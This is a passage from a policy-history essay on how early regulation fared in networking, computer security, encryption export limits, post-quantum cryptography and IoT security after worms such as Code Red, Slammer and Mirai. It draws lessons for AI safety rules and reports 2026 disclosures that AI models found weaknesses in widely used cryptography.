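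OSI was still a reasonable choice in the 1980s. The internet was a research network that barred commercial traffic until 1992, and businesses that wanted to link different kinds of computers had few other options. The National Research Council (1985) recommended that the Defense Department move gradually to OSI, even though it recognised that the new protocols were incompatible with TCP.

Government agencies began work on a common purchasing rule in September 1986, with 19 organisations taking part, according to History of Computer Communications. The Commerce Department issued the resulting Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) in August 1988 and made it compulsory for new network purchases from 15 August 1990. According to the second edition, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), its objectives included making networks cheaper through competition between suppliers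 and stimulating "the development of commercial products" that followed OSI. The mandate was therefore partly meant to increase the supply of the products that agencies had to buy.

### Left in the wrapping

A waiver was one of two legal ways for agencies to avoid OSI under GOSIP. The head of an agency could grant one if compliance would harm the mission of the computers' operator, or if it would cost the operator a great deal without matching savings elsewhere in government. Both grounds were easy to argue while OSI products were scarce. NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (June 1992) still told users that complete open systems were not yet available. When NIST announced a review of the policy, it acknowledged that there were fewer products on the market for OSI than for the internet protocols.

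To waive the OSI requirement, an agency had to write a decision, send NIST a copy, notify two committees of Congress and publish a notice. It was simpler to buy OSI to satisfy the rule and also buy TCP/IP to do the agency's work. GOSIP allowed this because it let agencies buy other protocols in addition to OSI "for the indefinite future".

Many agencies seem to have bought OSI products and not used them. In autumn 1994 the trade publication Tech Monitor cited observers as saying that agencies had left most of their compulsory OSI purchases in the wrapping. The report named no observers and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence. There seems to be no official total for the cost of the mandate, which would include the unused products, the waivers and the staff time spent planning for a changeover that never happened.

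*Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994) recounts that the use of TCP/IP kept growing despite the mandate, and that the government convened a panel to find out why. The panel started in September 1993 and had a draft ready by January. Its main conclusion, according to a Federal Register notice (1994), was that no single set of protocols could meet all the government's needs. On 15 May 1995, another notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (Federal Register, 1995), removed the requirement to specify OSI. Agencies were now to use "open, voluntary standards", including the internet's.

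GOSIP lasted less than seven years from publication, and less than five as a compulsory rule, which counts against the idea that early rules always lock in. It did have defenders. Most comments on the panel's draft from outside the United States were hostile, as were those of most standards organisations. But GOSIP was a purchasing standard that the Commerce Department could rewrite without Congress, and TCP/IP was visibly working.

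The Orange Book's approach took much longer to change. Its international successor, the Common Criteria, replaced it in 1999 but at first kept the heavy documentation and the evaluators' interpretations. The American branch of that scheme did not decide until 2014, 31 years after the Orange Book appeared, that broad evaluations of operating systems brought too little security to justify their cost. The market could not show that a rival method of evaluation worked better. It took independent researchers, who began finding holes in evaluated products in the late 1990s, to show that those products fared no better under attack than any others.

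Russell credits OSI with training a generation of network engineers, who went on to found companies, advise governments and teach. This benefit counts for less than it seems, because engineers would also have learned from working on something that succeeded. Lipner thinks that the Orange Book made manufacturers take security more seriously. The features of C2 are common today, though he leaves open whether they would have appeared anyway. By 2015, 17 countries were carrying out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results. Lipner still judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it drew researchers into work that led nowhere, such as mandatory controls that hardly anybody used.

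### Naming a technology or naming a result

GOSIP specified what agencies had to buy. It could instead have specified what their networks had to be able to do and let agencies choose the equipment. Milo Medin, who sat on the review panel for NASA, argued for this in March 1994, telling internet engineers that the real goal was interoperability and that agencies should answer for "end effects, not check off items". If the 1988 rule had required every new system to exchange mail and files with other agencies' systems, an agency could have complied in 1990 by using TCP/IP, and the government would have had no OSI mandate to repeal.

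A rule that specifies a result needs someone who can measure it. Interoperability is fairly easy to measure, since a tester can connect two machines and send a file. Security is much harder, because an evaluator can check that a system asks for a password but can't check that there is no other way in. That was a decent reason for the Orange Book to list features and design methods.

They did leave manufacturers some freedom in how to provide those features, but evaluators then restricted that freedom. Lipner describes a company whose system controlled access to files in an unusual way that satisfied the written requirement. The evaluators still made the company build an extra tool to report access rights in a form they could understand. A rule that is neutral between technologies on paper can become much less neutral when the people applying it expect a familiar design.

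Timing was partly to blame for GOSIP's failure. By 1995 hardly anyone would have chosen OSI, so a government that waited would have avoided the mistake. But ARPA had successfully imposed a technology even earlier. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the Arpanet's old protocol, which forced its contractors to adopt TCP/IP if they wanted to stay connected. ARPA controlled the network and had working software to hand out, while the Commerce Department was requiring buyers who had a good alternative to choose products that were still scarce. GOSIP's main fault was naming an unproven technology, and the early date made a wrong choice more likely. It was also never meant to prevent harm, so it is poor evidence about early safety rules.

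The Orange Book's choice of threat explains more of what went wrong than its early date does. The Common Criteria inherited the same weaknesses even though it arrived more than ten years after the Morris worm, when officials had plenty of failures to learn from. The Orange Book was written to protect secrets on shared military computers, and the government then applied its classes to a market that was moving to networked machines and had other worries. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's look back after thirty years, calls the classes well thought out but says that they fitted little beyond their original case. A 1983 standard that required manufacturers to refuse obvious passwords and ship their products with testing features off would have been just as early, and it would have needed no guess about the future, since Metcalfe had complained about the passwords ten years before.

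## Encryption export limits and the early move to post-quantum standards

The Orange Book dealt with who could open a file on a shared computer, while encryption protects a file or message even from people who get hold of a copy. The US government has twice set encryption policy well ahead of the trouble it feared. In the 1990s it let companies export only weak encryption, and software that still supported that encryption exposed web users to attack in 2015. In 2016 it began work on standards to withstand a kind of quantum computer that nobody had yet built. In December 2026 those standards turned out to be the fix for a different problem, which AI models had found.

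### Forty bits

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a number that the people communicating keep secret. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average finds the right one in half that time. The same machine would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

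Two computers with no earlier contact also need a way to agree on a key, which public-key encryption provides. In RSA, the oldest widely used kind, a server publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can scramble a message with the published number, but only someone who knows the primes can unscramble it. Factoring that number is much faster than trying every possible key of the same length, so RSA needs far longer keys than a cipher that can be broken only by guessing.

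US regulations classed encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on quick approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The corresponding limit for RSA was 512 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

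People knew how weak 40-bit keys were. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered the key to a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 seven cryptographers and engineers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. They recommended at least 75 bits, and 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every possible 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

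The government relaxed its encryption export limits in stages. At the end of 1996 it put the Commerce Department in charge of most encryption exports and allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to build in key recovery. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with any key length after a one-time review. The 40-bit limit had lasted less than eight years, and officials were able to change it without a new statute.

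### The Clipper chip

Export limits did not restrict encryption inside the United States, so the White House proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would scramble telephone calls with a classified algorithm and an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip and would hand over their halves for an authorised wiretap. Clipper was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard, much as they had hoped with OSI.

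Each call encrypted with the Clipper chip included an access field from which government agencies could recover that call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a check. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could find a field that passed but was useless to a wiretapper by trying random ones for an average of 42 minutes. That was too slow for most telephone calls but workable for e-mail. Few people bought Clipper products, and the government had given up on the chip by the end of 1996.

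Blaze's result let users keep Clipper's strong encryption while evading the wiretap, which removed the only reason to prefer Clipper to an ordinary scrambler. It did not make calls easier for strangers to overhear.

### FREAK and Logjam

The export limits continued to affect software after they were loosened. When a browser opens a secure connection, it lists the kinds of encryption it supports, and the server picks one. American servers had to work with foreign browsers in the 1990s, so programmers included "export-grade" options. After 2000 there was little reason to keep these options, but removing one could cut off older machines, and leaving it in seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested it.

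In March 2015 a team of researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions disclosed an attack called FREAK, which works as follows.

1. A browser asks a server for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the route between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server, which still supports that grade, replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject a key it never asked for, but several widely used programs had a bug that made them accept it.
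5. The attacker factors the key, which took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing in 2015, and can then read or alter the traffic.

Many servers created one export key at startup and used it until the next restart, so an attacker who factored it once could use it against many visitors. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable when the news broke, as were 12.2 percent of the million most popular domains.

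In May, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, which used the same switch to export grade, this time on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol and needed no bug in the browser. The server did not sign its choice of grade, so the browser could not tell if someone had changed it. Of the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent were vulnerable. Most of these shared a single 512-bit prime number, and after a week of computing on that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

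Researchers found both attacks and tested them thoroughly, but there seems to be no documented case of criminals using either. The engineers who maintain TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, had banned export-grade encryption from its new version in 2006. Servers kept offering it through the older version for another nine years, so the code written to comply with the export rule proved harder to remove than the rule itself.

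The export limits are poor evidence that regulators who try to make products safer early on will pick the wrong requirement. The limits were meant to keep foreign communications readable by American intelligence, and weak keys served that purpose. Officials did argue that wiretaps keep the public safe, and they may have been right about some investigations. But they were trading one kind of security for another, and a regulator who requires stronger encryption isn't making that trade.

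The export limits are better evidence about lock-in. Like them, an AI safety rule can leave unwanted code behind, although an obsolete safety check will more often waste money than create a vulnerability. Any fixed numerical limit also becomes outdated as computers get faster, whatever its purpose. The government meant the weakened encryption for foreign users, but the FREAK attack could also expose an American using a full-strength browser on an American website.

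### A standard for a machine that did not exist

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Quantum computers process information using the physics of very small particles, and they can solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary computers. Shor's method would break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, a newer public-key system with shorter keys.

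This danger falls between two of the grades of evidence described earlier. The attack was proven mathematically, but nobody could say when, or whether, anyone would build a machine large enough to run it. A strict reader could have called the danger speculative in 2016, and some people still did ten years later.

Waiting until a quantum computer could break current encryption was risky, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that information has to stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until the machine exists. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will be exposed too early. If files must stay secret for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes ten, the work is already late when the machine is less than 35 years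 away. Most people's shopping records don't need to stay secret for 75 years, but SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for at least that long.

NIST asked for proposals for post-quantum standards in December 2016. It received 82, accepted 69 as complete, then published those and invited everyone to attack them. Rainbow, a signature scheme, reached the final round before Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a laptop could break one version in a weekend. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a system for agreeing on keys that NIST was still considering as a backup, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not standardized either scheme, so no government had to recall anything.

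NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets computers agree on keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These problems can be pictured as a long list of linear equations with a small random error added to each. A student could solve the equations by elimination if there were no errors, but the errors make every known method too slow to be practical at the sizes NIST chose. The third standard, SLH-DSA, produces signatures using different mathematics, in case someone finds a weakness in lattices.

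In 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian federal systems to post-quantum standards would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Critics could have called that money wasted if no quantum computer had arrived and nothing else had gone wrong.

### The announcements of December 2026

AI models were testing post-quantum cryptography before they caused any alarm about older cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude took about 60 hours, and HAWK was still a candidate in NIST's standardization process. No production system depended on HAWK.

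Two more pieces of news came out in one week, and many readers confused them. One was a theoretical quantum attack on lattice encryption, which Anthropic published on 30 November. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack, and that one called it theoretically surprising. According to SMBlog, an attacker would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe to carry it out. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

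On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, also announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, NSA (2026) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

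Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The centre kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said the deadline was not optional and that doubts about whether quantum computers would ever arrive did not excuse missing it.

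In their own account on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always been present in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods and have brought forward their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

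Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list could have appeared without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reported that Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian also relayed a report from Bruce Schneier, whose unnamed source said that one common 256-bit curve was broken.

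Valsorda's interpretation seems the most likely, but outsiders can't test it while the methods stay secret. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written after the July findings, explains why some attacks are easier to check than others. If an attack recovers keys in a few hours, anyone can confirm it by running the code. A subtler speed-up may need a formal proof, and human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

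In the terms used for the earlier cases, the discovery is a known mechanism that has caused no reported harm. Governments responded before a failure, and they could do more than issue a warning because the replacement had been ready for two years.

### Ready for the wrong threat

The people who wrote the standards were preparing for quantum computers, but their approach also helps against a weakness that AI models found. They could have tried to keep RSA with longer keys, which Daniel Bernstein and colleagues calculated in 2017 would need to be about a terabyte. NIST instead looked for systems that did not depend on factoring or on the related problem behind elliptic curves. Such systems are safe from any attack that works only on those problems, whether it runs on a quantum computer or an ordinary one.

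The long public contest also mattered because it removed Rainbow and SIKE before anyone relied on them and exposed the surviving designs to years of attempted attacks. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing strengthens cryptography generally. Clipper's algorithm was classified, so outside experts had no comparable chance to attack it before the government began promoting it. Under GOSIP, the government had told agencies to buy products that were still scarce. For the post-quantum standards, most of the testing came before most of the compulsion. An executive order to speed up the transition followed in June 2026, almost two years after the standards.

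Early use also exposed faults while little depended on the new systems. A typical ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the common elliptic curve it supplements. As a result, when Google's Chrome browser turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in 2024, its opening message no longer fitted into one packet, and some servers and network equipment dropped the connection. Their makers had time to fix this. By December 2026, about 70 percent of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection, Whitehouse told reporters. Soghoian fears that organisations which start only now will rush the work, pay more and knock important systems offline.

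Early adopters were partly lucky. AI could have found the serious weakness in lattices instead of the older systems, and they would then have switched to the vulnerable system. Engineers had allowed for this by combining the lattice-based ML-KEM with an elliptic curve in many web connections, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. This is a sensible way to act early on uncertain knowledge, because users are still about as safe as before if the new system turns out to be weak.

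An earlier piece of official advice may have turned out much worse. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and in 2015 it told those who had not yet done so to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant systems. If Valsorda is right, some organisations that followed the 2005 advice paid to replace a system that is still secure with one that is not. Like the later effort, this was early action by experts in the same field, but it moved people to a single favoured replacement, which was not the one they would need twenty years later.

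The post-quantum effort also left a gap because engineers worried most about recorded traffic. They put encryption first and left signatures for later, since nobody can go back and forge a signature on a conversation that has already ended. If an attack on ordinary computers can recover a server's signing key, however, the attacker can impersonate the server today. Valsorda therefore treats signatures as work to do now. The 70 percent figure for British traffic covers encryption, and we can infer little from it about how many sites could still prove their identity.

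Officials and engineers now put much of their hope in "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) treats it as the real measure of readiness, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes it part of the post-quantum migration. The case for it is strong, particularly for hardware. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports an NSA warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

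The web's encryption was already agile in 2015, in that browser and server could choose among many algorithms. The FREAK and Logjam attacks worked by steering them to the weakest one. Agility protects people only if somebody also removes the old options. The NSA tells operators in its guidance to find and remove several unapproved methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten. The latest version of TLS blocks Logjam by making the server sign the whole negotiation, but most of those signatures still rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which are among the threatened standards.

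## Code Red, Slammer, Mirai and the first product rules

Unlike FREAK and Logjam, worms repeatedly did visible damage. Between 2001 and 2004, several spread through Windows computers, mostly by exploiting flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The US government left the response to industry, and large worms became rarer. In 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, and legislators began to write security rules for consumer products.

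### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server. The server failed to check the length of part of a visitor's request, the same kind of mistake as the finger hole of 1988. Microsoft (2001) dates its patch to the same day. The first Code Red worm appeared on 12 July.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm from a research network that covered one in 256 internet addresses and had no vulnerable machines. The first version spread slowly because a bug made every copy start its random number generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a corrected version came out and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 31 days earlier.

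Many of these machines must have been office computers that people switched off when they went home, because the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Their users probably did not know that they were running a web server. Few of the infected machines hosted busy commercial websites. The researchers found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines.

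Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, and people who followed the news knew it would start again on 1 August. Researchers tested 10,000 of the infected machines every day to see how many had the patch. In the last week of July, the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day. After the worm came back, the share rose from 32 to 64 percent. By mid-August, owners had patched about 60 percent of the machines in the United States, 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China.

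The usual estimate of Code Red's cost is $2.6 billion, from the consultancy Computer Economics. This includes Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same security hole in August. The estimate works out to more than $7,000 for each of the 359,000 infected machines, which seems far too high for a worm that users could remove by restarting the machine and block with a free patch.

### Slammer in ten minutes

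A worm that picks its targets at random spreads like an infectious disease. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted Code Red's growth to a standard equation from the study of epidemics:

dI/dt = K I (1 − I)

Here I is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, t is time, and K is the number of machines that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. The factor (1 − I) is the chance that a vulnerable machine the worm finds is not yet infected. Growth is exponential at first, then slows as more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected.

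In July, each machine infected with Code Red could initially compromise about 1.8 others an hour, a rate called K. When the worm returned in August, K was about 0.7 because there were fewer vulnerable machines to find. Each patch therefore also protects other people a little by slowing the worm's spread.

Staniford and colleagues warned in August 2002 that a better-designed worm could infect most of its targets within minutes. Slammer did so on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, and in a smaller version that other companies built into their own products. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and Ahmad (2002) forwarded the announcement, *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, to a security mailing list on 24 July.

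Slammer fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, while a computer infected with Slammer could send copies as fast as its bandwidth allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red.

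Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Reaching that number from one machine takes about 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling. The equation gives a longer time because later copies of the worm keep reaching machines that are already infected. By the equation, about half the vulnerable machines would be infected after 140 seconds, and 90 percent after about 165 seconds.

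Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 percent of vulnerable machines, longer than its early growth rate implied, mostly because of congestion. Early copies sent an average of 4,000 packets a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second, but the total levelled off at about 55 million a second after three minutes because many lines were full. By then, new copies were mostly competing with older ones for the same bandwidth.

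(The 8.5 seconds is a little doubtful. The researchers estimated that each early copy infected about seven machines a minute, and they seem to have divided 60 by seven. In the equation doubling takes 0.69/K, which would be about six seconds. Congestion matters even more if that is right.)

Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone did harm. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) list cancelled flights, failures of Bank of America cash machines, and trouble with data terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many networks began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but saved hardly any machines from infection, because Slammer had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. Incident response teams that warn people by telephone and e-mail are too slow to stop such a worm, and the researchers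 concluded that defences would have to be automatic.

Blaster followed in August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It spread through at least 8 million ordinary Windows PCs, by Microsoft's later count. Windows XP already included a firewall, which refuses unrequested connections and would have kept Blaster out, but Microsoft shipped it switched off.

### Microsoft's memo and the national strategy

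The main response came from Microsoft, whose software the worms exploited. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the company's change of policy to Code Red, to Nimda (a worm of September 2001 with at least five ways of spreading) and to ILOVEYOU, which had spread by e-mail in 2000. Michael Howard, a Microsoft engineer, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates in December 2001 and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Gates had read by the following Monday.

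On 15 January 2002 Gates told all employees that when new features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security." About 7,000 programmers were to stop work for all of February for security training, according to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* that cites *The New York Times*. Gates had offered a change to the Outlook mail program as an example of good practice, but The Register replied that getting that change had taken years of public humiliation. Outsiders had heard promises from Microsoft before, and Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by what it did next.

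By that test the first two years went badly, since Slammer and Blaster both came after the memo. Microsoft then began releasing patches on a fixed monthly schedule in October 2003. In August 2004 it issued Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on by default and pressed users to accept automatic patches. The company took programmers off the next version of Windows to finish the service pack.

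No law required any of this. The White House published its *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003, three weeks after Slammer, and ruled out federal regulation as a primary means of securing the network. It argued that broad rules on how companies must configure their systems would produce a lowest common denominator that new threats would soon overtake. The government made this lock-in argument when there were already plenty of demonstrated failures to legislate against. The strategy relied instead on sharing information, raising awareness and the government's own purchasing.

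### Why large worms became rarer

The best list of large worms, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, has 17 between 1998 and 2023. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines each one. Thirteen of the worms appeared in the six years from 1999 to 2004, and only four in the 19 years after that. Individuals seem to have written most of the early worms whose authors can be guessed at, while the last four came from criminal groups and, in 2017, from North Korea and Russia.

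The list has serious faults. A worm qualifies only if a public source claims it cost more than $800 million, and many of those claims come from news sites and company blogs that give no method. Johansmeyer credits MyDoom, an e-mail worm of 2004, with $67 billion, a figure that neither he nor Halstead and Righetti believe. Blaster and Mirai are missing. The list also ends in 2023, so it omits Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in 2025 through packages of shared code by stealing developers' credentials. But even if these faults were corrected, most of the large worms would still date from before 2005, so the decline looks real.

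Halstead and Righetti attribute it mainly to better security. Most of the early worms travelled as e-mail attachments, and from 2003 mail filters caught many more of them. When Microsoft made automatic patching the default in Windows XP, the share of users who were up to date rose from about 5 percent to 90 percent. Writing malicious programs also became harder. In one sample the average effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

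The Zotob worm of August 2005 was close to a natural experiment, and it supports this explanation. The worm was released less than a week after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and it disrupted computers at CNN and *The New York Times*. It spread mainly through Windows 2000. Windows XP with Service Pack 2 had the same flaw, but an attacker needed a login to exploit it over the network.

At the same time, though, home users were moving to broadband routers, which block most unrequested connections as a side effect of sharing one address among several computers. Attackers were also learning to make money by renting out hijacked computers or stealing bank details, which gave them a reason not to crash the network. Conficker infected about 10 million machines from 2008, but the criminals behind it hardly used them, apparently because it had attracted too much attention. Some of the decline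 may therefore have happened because attackers chose quieter methods.

Even so, voluntary action probably deserves much of the credit. It had two advantages that other industries lack. One company controlled the software on most of the world's PCs and could change the defaults on hundreds of millions of them with a single update. The worms were also hurting that company's customers and reputation, so it had good commercial reasons to pay for the work. Even with these advantages, the changes came only after about four years of worms.

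### Sixty-two passwords

Makers of cheap internet cameras had neither advantage. They competed on price, often selling under other companies' brands, and many had no way to send out updates. Owners usually didn't notice when their cameras were attacking someone else's website.

Mirai first appeared in August 2016. It built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that obey one operator, and it spread in a loop:

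1. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and unencrypted service.
2. When one answered, the device tried up to ten combinations of user name and password from a list of 62. These were factory settings such as "admin" and "admin".
3. If one worked, the device reported it to a central server.
4. Another server logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device began searching in its turn.

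Mirai's central servers make it slightly different from a pure worm, but it spread without anyone having to open or run anything. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017), the fullest study, found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Its early doubling time was 75 minutes, twice as long as Code Red's and more than 500 times as long as Slammer's. People had plenty of time to react, but hardly anyone was looking after the cameras.

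The operators used the botnet to flood websites with traffic. In September it knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline with about 620 gigabits a second, one of the largest floods seen until then. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that translated web names into numerical addresses, made Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites unreachable for hours at a time. The botnet's creators were three young Americans who had started by attacking *Minecraft* servers. They pleaded guilty in 2017 and got probation. They had also published their code, which let others build botnets of their own.

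Mirai exploited a weakness that was already known. In 2013 an anonymous researcher revealed that he had logged into about 420,000 devices with empty or factory passwords and used them to take a census of the internet. His project was harmless but illegal, and it demonstrated almost exactly what Mirai did three years later. No legislature acted on it.

Bruce Schneier had once proposed waiting to see what Microsoft's promises produced. In November 2016 he told a congressional committee that the market could not fix the problem of insecure connected devices, because the buyer and seller of a camera were both satisfied with it and the people it harmed had no part in the sale.

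### Three laws

California acted first with SB 327, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2018, 23 months after the attack on Dyn. The law took effect in January 2020 and requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features suited to what the device does and the information it handles. For devices that people can log into from outside the local network, giving each unit its own password or making the user set a new one before first use counts as reasonable. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

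Britain began with a voluntary code of 13 guidelines in October 2018, decided that manufacturers were adopting it too slowly, and made the first three compulsory from 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must not use the same default password across their products, must publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period. The British password rule is more careful than California's because it also forbids unique passwords that are easy to work out, such as those that count upward from one unit to the next. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

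The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, is much broader. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, except products with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. From 11 December 2027, makers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

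Its reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national incident response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The three laws came into full effect about three, seven and a half, and eleven years after the Dyn attack. The first came 46 years after Metcalfe's 1973 warning about passwords. The US Congress has required much less. A 2020 law requires the connected devices that federal agencies buy to meet NIST's guidelines, but it doesn't stop shops from selling devices that fall short of them.

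### What a ban on one flaw leaves out

Critics of these laws point out that attackers can still easily take over a camera with a unique password if its web page is badly written. Before Brown signed SB 327, the security researcher Robert Graham argued that the bill rested on a misunderstanding. He wrote that devices become safer when their makers remove insecure features, while the bill required makers to add secure ones.

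In November 2016 a new Mirai variant attacked home routers through a flaw in their remote maintenance service, which required no password. It failed to infect most of Deutsche Telekom's routers but crashed them, and about 900,000 customers lost their connections. The password laws would not have prevented that attack. In 2025 the Aisuru botnet, a descendant of Mirai, produced a flood of traffic that the network company Cloudflare measured at 29.7 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the size of the one that hit Krebs. Its operators had taken over devices through outdated software as well as factory settings.

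The laws also apply only to new products sold in certain markets. A camera from 2015 may run for another ten years. About 40 percent of the devices in the first Mirai botnet were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. A Californian rule helps in those countries only if manufacturers find it simpler to make one version for the whole world.

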